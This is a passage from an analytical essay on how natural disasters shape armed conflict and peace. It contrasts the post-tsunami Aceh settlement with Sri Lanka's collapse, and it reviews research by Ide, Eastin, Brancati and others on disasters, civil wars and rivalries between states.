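Yudhoyono surprised almost everyone, reportedly including GAM, by sending negotiators to meet the exiles in Helsinki on 27 January 2005. Ahtisaari insisted on a complete settlement rather than partial deals. Before the second round in February, GAM set aside independence and proposed "self-government" instead. The new term mattered because GAM had already rejected the "special autonomy" that Jakarta granted in 2001. After three more rounds, the two sides signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on 15 August. Its main terms were these:

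- Aceh would run its own public affairs, except for foreign affairs, defence, national security, monetary and fiscal matters, justice and freedom of religion.
- It would keep 70 percent of the revenue from its oil, gas and other natural resources.
- Within 18 months, Jakarta would make it legal to form local political parties in Aceh.
- GAM would demobilise 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons.
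- Jakarta would withdraw its reinforcements, leaving 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police.
- GAM members would receive an amnesty, and former fighters, political prisoners and civilians who had suffered losses would receive land, work or social security.
- Aceh would have a human rights court and a truth commission.

The clause on parties was a major concession because Indonesian law allowed only national parties. Jakarta feared that a local party might lead to a referendum like the one that ended Indonesian rule in East Timor in 1999. The memory of East Timor also made Jakarta wary of foreign observers. A month before the tsunami, Kalla said that third parties were not welcome in the peace process. SWP, a German research institute, noted that even as the talks concluded, it was unclear whether the government would accept international monitors.

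Jakarta did accept foreign monitors. The Aceh Monitoring Mission had unarmed observers from the European Union, Norway, Switzerland and five South-East Asian countries. AFP's *Former Aceh rebels disband military wing* (2005) counts about 240 of them. Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism* gives only 80, but that figure comes from an EU paper of December 2006, when the mission was ending. GAM disarmed in four stages, and after the monitors verified each stage, Jakarta withdrew more of its forces. The head of the mission could make binding rulings on disputes, and Ahtisaari had the final word on any that remained.

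By the end of 2005 GAM had offered 1,011 weapons, and the monitors had accepted 840 of them, according to Peace Accords Matrix. The German peace research institute BICC reports that 25,890 soldiers and 5,791 police had left Aceh by then. GAM disbanded its military wing that December. A year later Irwandi Yusuf won the governorship by a landslide, and the monitors left four days after the vote.

### Sri Lanka's dispute over aid

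The war in Sri Lanka had killed more than 60,000 people since 1983. The Tigers wanted a separate state for the mostly Hindu Tamil minority in the north and east. Most of the island's people are Sinhalese and largely Buddhist. Norway brokered a ceasefire in February 2002, and the two sides held six rounds of talks before negotiations stopped in April 2003. Fernando (2017) calls what followed a time of "no peace/no war". The ceasefire and talks gave Sri Lanka much more formal diplomacy to build on than Aceh had.

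The talks had tried to use aid as a path to peace. Stokke and colleagues explain that both sides needed money, because the war had emptied the government's budget and impoverished the Tamils. They agreed to repair the war zone before settling who would rule it. The Tigers wanted a self-governing authority to control the repairs, with a guaranteed place for themselves, but their Sinhalese opponents saw this as a step towards secession. In the 2004 election, voters brought in a coalition more hostile to the Tigers.

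The tsunami killed about 31,000 people in Sri Lanka, more than 9,000 of them in areas the Tigers held. Soon afterwards, the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, sent condolences to Sinhalese and Muslim victims, and many people helped victims from other ethnic groups. President Chandrika Kumaratunga asked, "Nature has treated us all equally. Can't we treat each other likewise?"

Within weeks the two sides were quarrelling over who should distribute the aid. As *Peace in its Wake?* recounts, the Tigers accused the government of keeping supplies from Tamil areas, and the government accused them of mismanaging what they received. Kumaratunga invited the Tigers to join a relief task force, but they rejected the offer as propaganda. They wanted foreign aid sent to them directly. The government feared that this would make them look like a state, and several donor countries, including the United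 States, classed them as terrorists. The government even stopped the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, from visiting the north-east.

Foreign donors pressed for a joint body, and in late June 2005 the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers agreed on the Post-Tsunami Operational Management Structure, or P-TOMS. Committees of government officials, Tigers and Muslims would recommend and monitor projects in the damaged areas, giving the Tigers a greater role in distributing more than $3 billion. A Sinhalese nationalist party left the governing coalition in protest and challenged the agreement in court. In July the Supreme Court suspended key parts of it as unconstitutional, and the government made little effort to revive it.

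In August gunmen killed the foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar, a Tamil who had campaigned abroad to have the Tigers banned. The government blamed the Tigers, who denied it. Norwegian officials monitoring the ceasefire counted 190 killings between February and October 2005, compared with 60 in all of 2004. In November Mahinda Rajapaksa won the presidency and took a harder line on Tamil autonomy. Prabhakaran threatened to return to war within a year unless there was a settlement. Full-scale fighting resumed, the ceasefire formally ended in 2008, and the army destroyed the Tigers in 2009.

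The tsunami cannot be the only cause of this, because tension had been rising before it. Stokke and colleagues think it briefly interrupted the escalation. P-TOMS then became a new failure between the two sides, which probably made another compromise harder.

### How one shock can open or close a deal

In both wars, each side had to compare a settlement with what it expected from fighting on, including further losses. A deal is possible if the government will concede at least the minimum the rebels will accept. A disaster can change how much the government will concede, how little the rebels will accept, or what a settlement is worth.

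An invented example shows how the same shock can have opposite effects. Control of a disputed province is worth 100 points, which a settlement can divide. In a war loosely modelled on Aceh, the rebels expect fighting to gain them the equivalent of 45 points after losses, so they will accept no less. The government expects 60 from fighting and will concede no more than 40, so no division satisfies both.

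After a disaster, donors offer aid worth 20 points, split equally between the two sides, but only if the fighting stops. With 10 points of aid, the rebels can now accept as few as 35 points of control. The government can concede as many as 50, because it would keep the other 50 and gain 10 in aid. Any division that gives the rebels between 35 and 50 points is now better for both sides than war.

In a war loosely modelled on Sri Lanka, the rebels again expect 45 points from fighting, but the government expects only 50. A deal that gives the rebels between 45 and 50 points is already possible, though the two sides have not reached one. The same 20 points of aid arrive, but each side gets its half whether it fights or settles, so the aid favours neither choice. However, the rebels run their own relief effort successfully and conclude that they are stronger than they thought. They now expect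 55 points from fighting, not counting the aid. The government disagrees and still offers no more than 50, so a deal is no longer possible.

| Invented war | Least the rebels accept | Most the government concedes | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Aceh, before the disaster | 45 | 40 | None |
| Like Aceh, after it | 35 | 50 | 15 points |
| Like Sri Lanka, before the disaster | 45 | 50 | 5 points |
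| Like Sri Lanka, after it | 55 | 50 | None |

The actual difference between Aceh and Sri Lanka was less clear-cut. Donors fed people in Aceh without waiting for peace, though rebuilding the province over several years would have been much harder during a war. In Sri Lanka, the government may instead have become unable to concede enough for a deal. If a court and an angry coalition partner reduce the most it can concede from 50 to 40, no deal is possible even if the rebels still ask for only 45.

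A deal that would benefit both sides can also fail if the rebels expect the government to cheat once they have disarmed. Suppose the rebels in the war like Aceh's are offered 50 points, 40 from control and 10 from aid, but would get only 10 if the government attacked after they disarmed. Fighting on is worth 45 points to them, so they should sign only if they are at least 87.5 percent sure that the government will keep its word. If they disarm in stages and monitors expose cheating early, while the rebels can still fight well enough to get 38 points, they need to be only about 58 percent sure.

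GAM had good reason to worry about this. Guerrillas who came down from the hills during the 2002 truce became known to the authorities, who arrested or attacked some of them when the truce collapsed. The Helsinki agreement addressed this danger through staged withdrawals and binding rulings.

### Rival explanations

*Wave of peace?* (Gaillard, Clavé and Kelman, 2008) treats Aceh as a case of disaster diplomacy. Kelman and Gaillard's article for the Humanitarian Practice Network argues that the tsunami sped up talks that had only just begun, and the dates support this. But earlier diplomacy cannot explain why Sri Lanka turned out differently. It had already had a ceasefire, a Norwegian mediator and six rounds of talks, but a diplomatic channel was not enough, as with Greece and Turkey in 2020.

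Enia argues that the tsunami gave rebels a chance to show they could govern by looking after their people. GAM brought supplies down from the hills and helped bury the dead, but the army kept it from controlling any of the aid. Enia thinks this exposed GAM's weakness and forced it to lower its demands. The Tigers, who already had taxes, police and courts, ran relief fairly well and came away more confident. The invented war that resembles Sri Lanka's works in much the same way.

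This explanation fits the Tigers better than GAM. The 2003–04 offensive had already revealed GAM's weakness, and GAM dropped independence within about two months of the tsunami, before anyone could judge much of the reconstruction. The Indonesian state did not look competent either. In a survey that Waizenegger cites, people in Aceh said private individuals had provided 86 percent of the help they received in the first 48 hours and the government only 5 percent. GAM's spokesman won the governorship two years later, which would have been unlikely if GAM had lost its standing with the Acehnese. Even in Sri Lanka, the Tigers' strength first led the government to sign P-TOMS, which opponents in Colombo then stopped. Enia presents the idea as a hypothesis that two cases cannot properly test.

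*Peace in the wake of disaster?* (Le Billon and Waizenegger, 2007) attributes the outcomes to how the tsunami reshaped "governable spaces", the areas each side could control and administer. The tsunami opened Aceh to people the army had kept out. GAM had few armed units in the coastal areas where most of the relief work happened, which made it easier to keep relief separate from the peace talks. In Sri Lanka, the Tigers already ruled part of the damaged coast, so nobody could deliver aid there without taking a position on their authority.

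Geography helps explain why aid was so much more divisive in Sri Lanka than in Aceh. *Can Natural Disasters Precipitate Peace?* (Egorova and Hendrix 2014) advises separating negotiations over relief from negotiations over peace. That advice has limits, because Jakarta could follow it partly because it held the coast, and Colombo did not have the same choice. But geography does less to explain why Jakarta, with thousands of extra troops in Aceh and a weakened enemy, chose to negotiate rather than fight for victory.

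Beardsley and McQuinn (2009), in *Rebel groups as predatory organizations*, focus instead on how the rebels were funded. The Tigers had lucrative sources of funds outside Sri Lanka, so they depended less on local people, had less reason to compromise and saw relief aid as a threat. GAM lacked such funds and had to attend more to what the Acehnese needed. The International Crisis Group's briefing supports this contrast, since it describes GAM's taxes in Aceh as helping to pay for its exiled leaders' work in Sweden. The Tigers, by contrast, received donations from Tamils overseas.

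Funding may well explain why the same disaster affected the two groups differently. It cannot explain the timing on its own, because GAM had much the same sources of money when it refused to give up its demand for independence in 2003, and the Tigers had theirs when they signed a ceasefire in 2002. It also does not explain the end of P-TOMS, which the Tigers had accepted.

All these accounts focus more on the rebels than on the two governments. Morfit (2007), in *The Road To Helsinki*, argues that Jakarta faced harder political problems than GAM did and that its success strengthened civilian control of the army. Stokke and colleagues stress the difference between a strong new government in Jakarta and a weak coalition in Colombo. This difference explains the most with the fewest assumptions. Yudhoyono could keep the army behind a deal it disliked, while Kumaratunga lost a coalition partner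 over a committee to distribute aid. The rebels' finances and territory also help explain why GAM was ready to accept an offer and why aid was such a dangerous subject in Sri Lanka.

### How much the peace in Aceh owes to the tsunami

The agreement turned 20 in August 2025. Tanamal (2025), in *Aceh peace accord leaves a legacy of mutual understanding, dignity*, reports that it turned a fragile ceasefire into a lasting peace after two earlier truces had failed.

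The tsunami was probably a major reason the agreement was signed in 2005. Waizenegger interviewed 61 people in 2006 and concluded that peace would have been "highly unlikely" without it, even though GAM was at its weakest. (Climate Diplomacy wrongly cites the same work for the view that the disaster had no significant effect.) In a 2005 article, International Crisis Group also ranked the tsunami above the new leaders, the mediator and GAM's losses. Both relied on hindsight. The strongest support comes from before the disaster, when the October deal had just failed, the exiles were warning their commanders against Jakarta and Kalla opposed outside involvement. But Kalla had brought in Ahtisaari by Christmas, so a later agreement was possible without the tsunami, though it might have offered GAM less and had no European monitors.

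The tsunami has much less to do with why the peace has lasted. The monitors left in December 2006, and reconstruction funding was due to run out in 2008. The agreement also survived even though Jakarta did not keep all of it. A 2006 law dropped the promise to try soldiers in civilian courts for crimes against civilians. It also cut Aceh's share of resource revenue, to 60 percent according to Kelman and Gaillard and to between 15 and 55 percent according to Waizenegger. Aspinall's *Peace without justice?* (2008) found that the human rights court and truth commission still did not exist.

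GAM objected to the law but did not go back to war. It had given up its weapons by then, so it had less to gain from fighting and Jakarta had less need to make concessions. Peace was about to bring GAM the governorship. Aspinall (2006), in *Aceh*, also noticed a remarkable change of attitude among the main players and very little violence. The chance to hold office explains better than the memory of the tsunami why former rebels kept to a weakened agreement, though without the tsunami there might have been no agreement.

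## Weakening the fighters and pausing civil wars

The tsunami gave both sides in Aceh reasons to sign an agreement. In some other civil wars, fighting has eased after a disaster simply because the fighters could not attack as often. Such a lull can last for months while both sides keep their aims and their hatred of each other. This effect probably matters less between rival states, because they may go years without exchanging fire and a flood would have few attacks to interrupt.

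### How the same losses can reduce or increase fighting

Fighting in Kashmir eased after the 2005 earthquake for several reasons. Tobias Ide, a political scientist at Murdoch University in Australia, writes in Peace News' *Disasters as Drivers of Peace?* that the earthquake killed many fighters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group India later blamed for the Mumbai attack, and destroyed its camps. The group also felt obliged to help survivors. The Indian army could not exploit the group's weakness because it was busy with relief and repairs of its own.

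Disasters can also hold back a government by damaging roads and diverting soldiers. The Indus floods of 2010 covered a fifth of Pakistan and destroyed 400 bridges and more than 5,000 miles of road. *Do Natural Disaster Prolong Civil Conflict?* (Eastin 2017) recounts that the army sent about 70,000 troops and most of its helicopters to help the victims. It postponed offensives near the Afghan border against the Taliban and the Haqqani network, another militant group. The delay gave the militants time to recover.

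Fighters sometimes hold back because attacking disaster victims would look bad. Myanmar's military government reduced its violence for a time after Cyclone Nargis in 2008, once it had let in some foreign aid and was under international scrutiny. The Kurdistan Workers' Party presented its 1999 ceasefire as a humanitarian gesture after the İzmit earthquake, although it had decided to stop fighting for other reasons. Ide finds that concern for reputation restrains fighters less often than physical losses and the demands of relief do.

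The same losses can make a war worse. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Risk for armed conflict increases immediately after climate-related disasters* (2020) reports that a drought in Mali in June 2009 helped Al-Qaeda recruit fighters and operate over a wider area. After the 1972 earthquake in Managua, Nicaragua's capital, mismanaged relief strengthened the Sandinista rebellion. A weakened enemy is also a tempting target. If a flood cuts an army post off from reinforcements, nearby rebels can attack it at less risk.

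Which side loses more depends on what each one needs to keep fighting. Armies with trucks and tanks need bridges more than lightly armed rebels do. But Tominaga and Lee (2021), in *When Disasters Hit Civil Wars*, argue that rebels who live off natural resources are especially vulnerable, because a sudden disaster can easily cut off their income. Drought also drained the resources of the militant group Al-Shabaab in Somalia in 2010–11. The group had to retreat from its positions in the capital, but the war went on.

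People outside the war may also want calm. Zhao (2026), in *Natural Disaster and Conflict Dynamics in Civil War*, found less violence after disasters in parts of Myanmar where companies had invested heavily in extracting resources. Zhao argues that these companies wanted stability so they could resume production. The effect faded as their licences approached expiry, which fits this explanation.

Violence can rise before a disaster if people see it coming. Zhao and Mahmoud Osman, a NASA scientist, compared ordinary droughts in sub-Saharan Africa, which people can anticipate, with flash droughts, which they cannot. The two kinds do similar damage to farming, but violence increased only before the ordinary ones. A group that expects to be weaker next season may doubt that its enemy will still honour today's terms, so it may fight while it is strong. Comparing the months before and after a drought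 can therefore mislead, because if violence rises in anticipation and then returns to its usual level, the drought will seem to have brought calm.

### Ide's 36 cases

To find out how often each result occurs, Ide (*Catastrophes, Confrontations, and Constraints*, 2023) studied 36 disasters. Each had killed more than 1,000 people in an area of armed conflict recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that tracks organised violence. The cases span 22 countries between 1990 and 2015 (Ide, *Climate Change, Disasters and Armed Conflict*, 2023). Ide chose them by the size of the disaster, not by what followed, so they include the many disasters after which nothing changed.

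Ide judged whether fighting escalated, eased or stayed about the same after each disaster. It stayed about the same in 18 of the 36 cases, escalated in nine and eased in nine. The lulls usually lasted 6 to 12 months. A related article, *Rise or Recede?* (2023), combines figures on the fighting with qualitative evidence for 21 climate-related disasters in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Fighting escalated after six of them (29 percent), eased after seven (33 percent) and did not change after eight (38 percent).

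These shares are rough. If the 36 cases were a random sample, nine lulls would be consistent with a true rate of about 14 to 41 percent. Civil wars also intensify and subside without disasters, so some of the 18 changes would have happened anyway. Ide tried to account for this by tracing how each disaster affected the combatants, which is reasonable but depends on judgement. The Kurdish ceasefire of 1999, for example, had another cause but could easily be mistaken for an effect of an earthquake.

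Lulls of 6 to 12 months are much longer than the truces in the Philippines, which ended within weeks. Both findings can be true because a truce is only an agreement to stop fighting, and a lull can continue after the agreement ends if the fighters have not yet replaced their men and supplies.

### Finding the conditions behind each result

Ide looked for the conditions behind each result with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for comparing a moderate number of cases while keeping the details of each. The researcher records which conditions were present in each case and what happened. A "truth table" then groups the cases by type, with one row for each combination of conditions, as *QCA for Field Research* (2025) explains. The table below groups 12 invented wars this way.

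| Country very vulnerable to disasters | One side weakened | Other side able to exploit this | Number of wars | Fighting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | Escalated |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 | Eased |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | Unchanged |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Unchanged |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | Unchanged |

In the very vulnerable countries where one side was weakened, the wars escalated if the other side could exploit the weakness and eased if it could not. In the less vulnerable countries where one side was weakened, the fighting did not change in either case, so a researcher can merge the last two rows of the table into one. The method consists mainly of simplifying the table in this way.

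Real cases are seldom this consistent. If one of the four wars that eased had escalated instead, that row would be only 75 percent consistent, and the researcher would go back to the exception to look for a missing condition. The number of rows doubles with each added condition, so six conditions make 64 possible combinations, more than Ide's 36 cases could fill.

Ide found that fighting changed only in countries that were highly vulnerable to disasters, and only when the disaster affected at least one side. Fighting escalated when the disaster shifted power enough for one side to step up its attacks. Ide also lists rebels acting on grievances as a path to escalation. Fighting eased when the disaster weakened one side and the other could not take advantage, as in Kashmir.

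This explanation is plausible, but it becomes circular if researchers infer that an army could not attack from the fact that it did not. For Kashmir, the Indian army's relief duties provide separate evidence. In a stricter test, researchers would judge each side's ability to attack from troop numbers, supplies and relief duties before seeing any figures on the fighting.

Ide also examined Covid-19 during the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan, Nigeria and the Philippines. According to a review of *Catastrophes, Confrontations, and Constraints*, the pandemic again led to more or less fighting depending on the strategic situation. Because a virus does not destroy bridges or weapons, this result suggests that the pattern does not depend on physical damage. Four wars are too few to estimate how often a pandemic has either effect.

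In *De-escalation and Diplomacy*, Ide, Hayes and colleagues (2025) argue that research has focused too much on conflict. They use Kashmir after the 2005 earthquake and Bangladesh after Cyclone Sidr in 2007 to illustrate how constraints on fighters can briefly reduce violence. The two cases show that such lulls occur but not how often, since they were chosen to illustrate the argument. Kashmir is also a less clear example, because at least one early account described the violence there as unabated.

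The article also discusses diplomacy between states, citing Australia's aid to Indonesia after the 2018 Sulawesi earthquake and to Tonga after the 2022 volcanic eruption. Australia was not a rival of either country, so these cases provide little evidence about whether aid can reconcile enemies.

Ide hopes that mediators will use such lulls, because people who want to wreck a peace process are less active then and trust is easier to build when there is less violence. He bases this mostly on other research on mediation. Egorova and Hendrix also considered active international mediators pivotal when they compared Indonesia with Sri Lanka, though Sri Lanka had Norwegian mediators and still went back to war.

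### Do disasters bring governments to the table?

A government that needs its money and soldiers for disaster relief has a reason to talk to rebels. Joakim Kreutz tested this idea on conflicts between governments and separatists from 1990 to 2004, counting new negotiations, ceasefires and peace agreements in the 12 months before and after disasters. The results gave the idea some support. Kreutz's dissertation, *Dismantling the Conflict Trap*, concludes that governments become more willing to negotiate and agree to ceasefires after disasters. It does not mention a similar increase in peace agreements.

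This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the talks might have begun that year anyway. The restriction to separatists also matters, because a government can offer them autonomy in one region, as Indonesia did in Aceh. Rebels who want to rule the whole country are harder to satisfy with a partial concession.

Eastin points out that a ceasefire may help insurgents escape and rearm. An increase in ceasefires helps relief workers, but it is only weak evidence that peace is closer, because two exhausted armies may sign a truce either to negotiate or just to recover.

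### Do disasters start civil conflicts?

Brancati (2007), in *Political Aftershocks*, analysed 185 countries from 1975 to 2002 and found that earthquakes made conflict within countries more likely. Brancati chose earthquakes because politics does not affect when or where they happen, which makes them close to a natural experiment. The effect was greater when strong earthquakes hit densely populated areas, in poorer countries and where there was already conflict. Brancati argues that people compete for food, water, housing and aid when these suddenly become scarce.

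*Earthquakes and Civil War*, which uses seismologists' records from 1947 to 2001, also finds that moderate earthquakes raise the risk of civil war, but that stronger and rarer ones reduce it. This contradicts Brancati on the effect of magnitude. One possible explanation is that a moderate earthquake creates shortages and anger but leaves people able to fight, while a very strong one leaves them unable to. The two studies also cover different years, and Brancati's covers conflict within states more broadly. Neither result is much help to a mediator dealing with a particular earthquake.

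Using data on 163 countries from 1990 to 2017, Caso and colleagues did not find that disasters cause armed conflict. They conclude that conflict contributes to disasters by leaving societies more vulnerable to hazards. This reverse causation is less of a problem for Brancati, whose measure is based on earthquakes themselves rather than the number of deaths.

### Do disasters help wars end?

Eastin studied 224 civil wars in 86 countries from 1946 to 2005 and found that wars lasted longer in countries with more frequent rapid-onset disasters. Each additional disaster per year, averaged over the war, increased its expected length by about 20 percent, and the increases compounded. The expected length was 938 days with no disasters, 1,345 days with two a year (43 percent longer), and 2,310 days with five. Slow-onset disasters such as droughts did not significantly lengthen wars.

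Eastin used the number of disasters per year, so a long war did not score higher just because it lasted longer. The effects of a country's size and terrain are harder to rule out. A large country such as India has many floods and storms every year, and also has remote regions where a small insurgency can survive for decades. Statistical controls can account for these factors only as well as the available data measure them.

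Aleksandra Egorova and Cullen Hendrix reached a similar conclusion in the Korbel School's *A Silver Lining* (2016). They re-analysed data from an earlier study of how long civil wars last, with each government and rebel group treated as a pair. The more rapid-onset disasters a country had in a year, the less likely the war was to end that year. Wars were also less likely to end in years of unusually good rain, probably because rebels depend on local harvests. Both effects were stronger in Africa and Asia, where more people live off farming. Egorova and Hendrix call the findings preliminary and note that they are averages, so some disasters may still shorten wars.

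Both studies attribute this to the damage disasters do to the government. It has to pay for relief while tax revenue falls, its soldiers leave the front to help, and the disaster destroys roads its vehicles need. Foreign aid seldom covers the shortfall. Eastin counts 373 disasters in 2010, of which two received more than 95 percent of all international donations and 317 received nothing. Most disasters therefore bring far less money than the sum that gave influential people in Aceh a reason to want peace.

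Two views of stalemates appear to conflict. The political scientist William Zartman argued that the moment is ripe for negotiation when both sides are stuck in a stalemate that hurts them, while Eastin thinks disasters prolong wars by making such stalemates more likely. But a ripe moment also requires that the parties see a way to negotiate. If they don't, a disaster that leaves both sides unable to win will prolong the war.

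More talks can also coincide with longer wars, because many civil wars end without a negotiated settlement. In Kreutz's data on how conflicts ended between 1946 and 2005, many stopped under unclear circumstances, with neither a victory nor a peace agreement.

| What happens that year | Ordinary year | Disaster year |
|---|---|---|
| New talks begin | 20 wars | 30 wars |
| Fighting eases for at least six months but does not end | 15 | 25 |
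| War ends in a settlement | 4 | 5 |
| War ends in a victory | 3 | 1 |
| War peters out | 5 | 3 |
| All wars that end | 12 | 9 |

Fewer civil wars end after a disaster, because the army has lost its chance to win or to wear the rebels down. If the chance of ending stayed at 12 percent every year, the average war would last a little over eight years, and at 9 percent it would last about 11. A researcher who counts talks, lulls or settlements instead will report that disasters help, since talks, for example, begin in 50 percent more wars.

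In these invented wars, the disaster promotes negotiation, mostly by preventing other endings. Whether that is bad depends on which ending it prevented. A longer war usually means more deaths, but a quick military victory can also be terrible for the people on the losing side.

### What disasters do to an agreement already signed

A disaster can also disrupt a signed peace agreement. In *Trading peace for hazard management?* (2026), Maekawa and Gizelis used data from 1992 to 2015 on 33 comprehensive peace agreements that ended civil wars to see whether natural hazards did more harm to an agreement where United Nations peacekeepers or political missions were present. The opposite might seem more likely, since a mission brings engineers, trucks and money that a poor government lacks.

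Their measure scores each provision of an agreement every year from 0, for no progress, to 3, for full implementation, and expresses the total as a percentage of the highest possible score. For example, an agreement with 20 provisions that earned 42 of a possible 60 points would score 70 percent. Maekawa and Gizelis counted hazards from a database of events that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for foreign help.

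UN missions tend to go to particular kinds of countries, so Maekawa and Gizelis matched cases with similar histories of hazards and similar provisions for sharing power. This left 98 yearly observations with a mission and 128 without. Without a mission, the predicted score was 69.4 percent in years with the fewest hazards and 71.4 percent in years with the most (eight or nine), but the margins of error overlap, so this is not good evidence of an improvement. With a mission, the predicted score fell from 70.0 to 66.0 percent.

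A drop of four points is modest. In the agreement with 20 provisions, it would equal slightly less than one provision going from fully carried out to not started. But each year's progress builds on the last, so a delay can carry over. The result held when Maekawa and Gizelis left the previous year's score out of the model, but a related result about the size of missions did not.

They suggest three reasons for the drop. Peacekeepers put aside their main work to provide relief, and a government that has come to rely on them cannot easily take over that work. The UN also coordinates relief mostly with the government, which may gain popularity and territory, so the rebels have reason to fear that the terms they signed will not hold. Finally, floods block the patrols that discourage attacks and gather information. Further analysis supported the first two explanations but not the third.

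South Sudan has had both severe floods and a faltering peace agreement. Floods in 2021, the worst in 60 years, affected more than 835,000 people, and UN peacekeepers built over 70 kilometres of dykes to protect the city of Bentiu. That December, the body monitoring the agreement expressed concern about delays in uniting the rival armed forces. Floods came again in July 2024, and the following month the election commission announced that it lacked the money to start registering voters. The government later postponed the election.

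Maekawa and Gizelis think the UN mission could have supported the election if it had not diverted staff and funds to the floods. They acknowledge that floods were not the only cause of the earlier delays. Dry weather alone probably would not have been enough, since leaders who must hand over soldiers or face voters have their own reasons to wait.

The comparison does not show that peacekeepers are bad for peace. When hazards are set aside, agreements with a UN mission scored slightly better, and protecting a city with a dyke is a considerable achievement. Countries that receive missions may also be more fragile in ways that matching on two characteristics does not capture. The clearest practical lesson is that a mission needs spare people and money for disasters, so that it can build a dyke without neglecting the agreement it came to support.

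## Turning anger outward and raising hostility between states

A disaster can hasten the next confrontation between rival states. The stricken country's leader may start a dispute abroad to deflect blame at home, or a rival may take advantage of the damage. Researchers can in principle tell the two apart by checking which state acted first.

### From blame at home to a dispute abroad

Diversionary hostility is aggression abroad meant to distract the public from failure at home. After a disaster, survivors may blame the government because they waited days for help or learned that officials ignored the building code. A leader who fears losing office may then turn public attention to a foreign enemy, perhaps by sending a warship into disputed waters. If the enemy responds in kind, the two states have a militarized dispute, and the leader hopes that citizens will unite behind the government.

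Governments that mishandle disaster preparation or relief often face public anger. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, report ample evidence of protests and riots in such cases. But unrest is far from automatic. Ide, Kristensen and Bartusevičius (2021), in *First comes the river, then comes the conflict?*, linked unrest after floods to the combination of a large population, a democratic government, and either a very destructive flood or ethnic groups excluded from power. Money from relatives abroad also seems to help prevent violence. Pizzi, Wu and Mitchell, in *Reducing Post-Disaster Conflict Risk through Migrant Remittances*, found less political violence after disasters in countries that receive more of this money, probably because victims who can use it to rebuild depend less on the state.

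The link between trouble at home and conflict abroad is easier to study with economic trouble than with disasters. Mitchell and Prins, in *Rivalry and diversionary uses of force* (2004), found that high inflation made a state more likely to start a militarized dispute if it had a rival, and less likely if it did not. This fits the diversion account well, since a leader needs an enemy people already fear. They also found that democratic leaders have the strongest incentive to divert attention but fewer opportunities, because their politics are transparent. Foreign governments can presumably see the trouble coming and avoid giving them a pretext.

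These results fit the diversion account poorly. Floods seem to cause unrest mainly in democracies, where leaders find diversion hardest. Autocrats can divert attention more easily but may have less to fear from flood victims. Unlike inflation, disasters also reduce a state's capacity for aggression, since soldiers digging out survivors cannot mass at a border. If leaders do divert attention after disasters, they probably favour gestures that require few resources, such as threats and naval patrols.

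### Striking while a rival is weak

The other explanation is that a disaster can weaken one state enough to make war worthwhile for its rival, even if the public isn't angry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two equally strong states each hold half of something worth 100 points. The winner of a war would take everything, but each side would lose 20 points from the fighting. With an even chance of winning, a state expects 50 − 20 = 30 points from war, so it prefers to keep its 50. Then an earthquake cripples its rival, and the state's chance of winning rises to 80 percent. It now expects 80 − 20 = 60 points from war, so it gains by attacking before the rival recovers.

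A state that expects to be the victim has a reason to attack before any disaster happens. If it waits and the earthquake comes, its rival will attack and leave it with an expected 20 − 20 = 0 points. If the earthquake does not come, the state keeps its 50. Attacking now is worth 30 points, so the state should attack if it thinks the chance of such an earthquake is above 40 percent.

Sawada (2025), in *Natural Disasters, Asymmetric Exposure, and War*, combines both motives in one mathematical model. When two groups are about equally exposed to disasters, war follows a disaster that happens to hurt one of them much more. When one group is far more exposed, it may attack before a disaster strikes. Disasters cause war in both cases, but in the second case war is more common in periods without a disaster, so disasters would seem to prevent it, much as foreseeable droughts can seem to calm civil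 wars.

Some evidence suggests that governments do look ahead in this way. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Bas and McLean 2021) separated disaster risk from disasters that actually occurred, and found that greater risk was associated with more conflict between states. But most governments never face anything close to a 40 percent chance of a crippling disaster. That threshold would be lower if war did little damage or the victor's gains lasted for generations, but even then few leaders would risk a war because of an earthquake forecast.

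The model also implies that a disaster that hits two states equally should not tempt either to start a conflict. Devlin and Hendrix (2014), in *Trends and Triggers Redux*, found a similar pattern with rainfall. Pairs of states with low or very variable rainfall over the long run had more militarized disputes, but disputes became less likely in years when both states were drier than usual. Perhaps a dry year for both leaves neither with an advantage to exploit or much money to fight with.

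### Who attacked whom

Travis Nelson of the University of Vermont used disasters since 1950 that killed at least 10,000 people to test whether opponents exploit a stricken state's weakness or its government starts a conflict to divert anger at home. According to *Starting a War in the Aftermath of Disaster* (2010), a summary of the study, Nelson found "not a single case" in which an opponent began a conflict with the stricken state in the aftermath. Stricken states did sometimes start conflicts themselves, mostly when the disaster had caused or worsened civil conflict and the government had badly mismanaged the recovery.

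This favours diversion over exploitation, but disasters on that scale are rare, so the absence of attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. If rivals exploited one in every 20 such disasters, a sample of 30 would still include no attacks about a fifth of the time. The threshold of 10,000 deaths also excludes smaller disasters, after which an attacker might face less outrage.

Jun and Sethi (2021), in *Extreme weather events and military conflict over seven centuries in ancient Korea*, studied three neighbouring kingdoms between 18 BCE and 660 CE. A kingdom hit by extreme weather was more likely to be invaded, apparently because food shortages weakened its defences. It was no more likely to launch an invasion itself.

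A modern state can import grain, and its neighbours have to consider how allies, trading partners and the United Nations will react if they invade an earthquake zone. The relationship between climate and war has also changed. *The East Asian Climate-Warfare Nexus Underwent a Paradigm Shift*, a study of 1400 to 1980, found that industrial societies absorbed climatic shocks much better than earlier ones. The Korean record is therefore good evidence that states can exploit a neighbour's disaster, but poor evidence of how often they do so now.

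### The 2022 study of rivalries

*Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* is the most direct test of how disasters affect rivals. Its four University of Iowa researchers start from the observation that hostility between rivals stays fairly stable for years and changes only after a major shock. They expected disasters to increase hostility because a disaster strains the state's ability to protect people and exposes a leader who failed to prepare, though in theory such a shock could also make peace possible.

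Between 1900 and 2010, disputes between rivals came sooner when a disaster had struck, especially where the rivals had serious internal strife and several enemies. Both conditions would make sense if leaders were diverting attention. A leader who already faces riots or a rebellion can lose less popularity before falling from power, so a failed relief effort is more dangerous. A leader with several rivals can choose which to confront, including some too weak or too busy to hit back hard.

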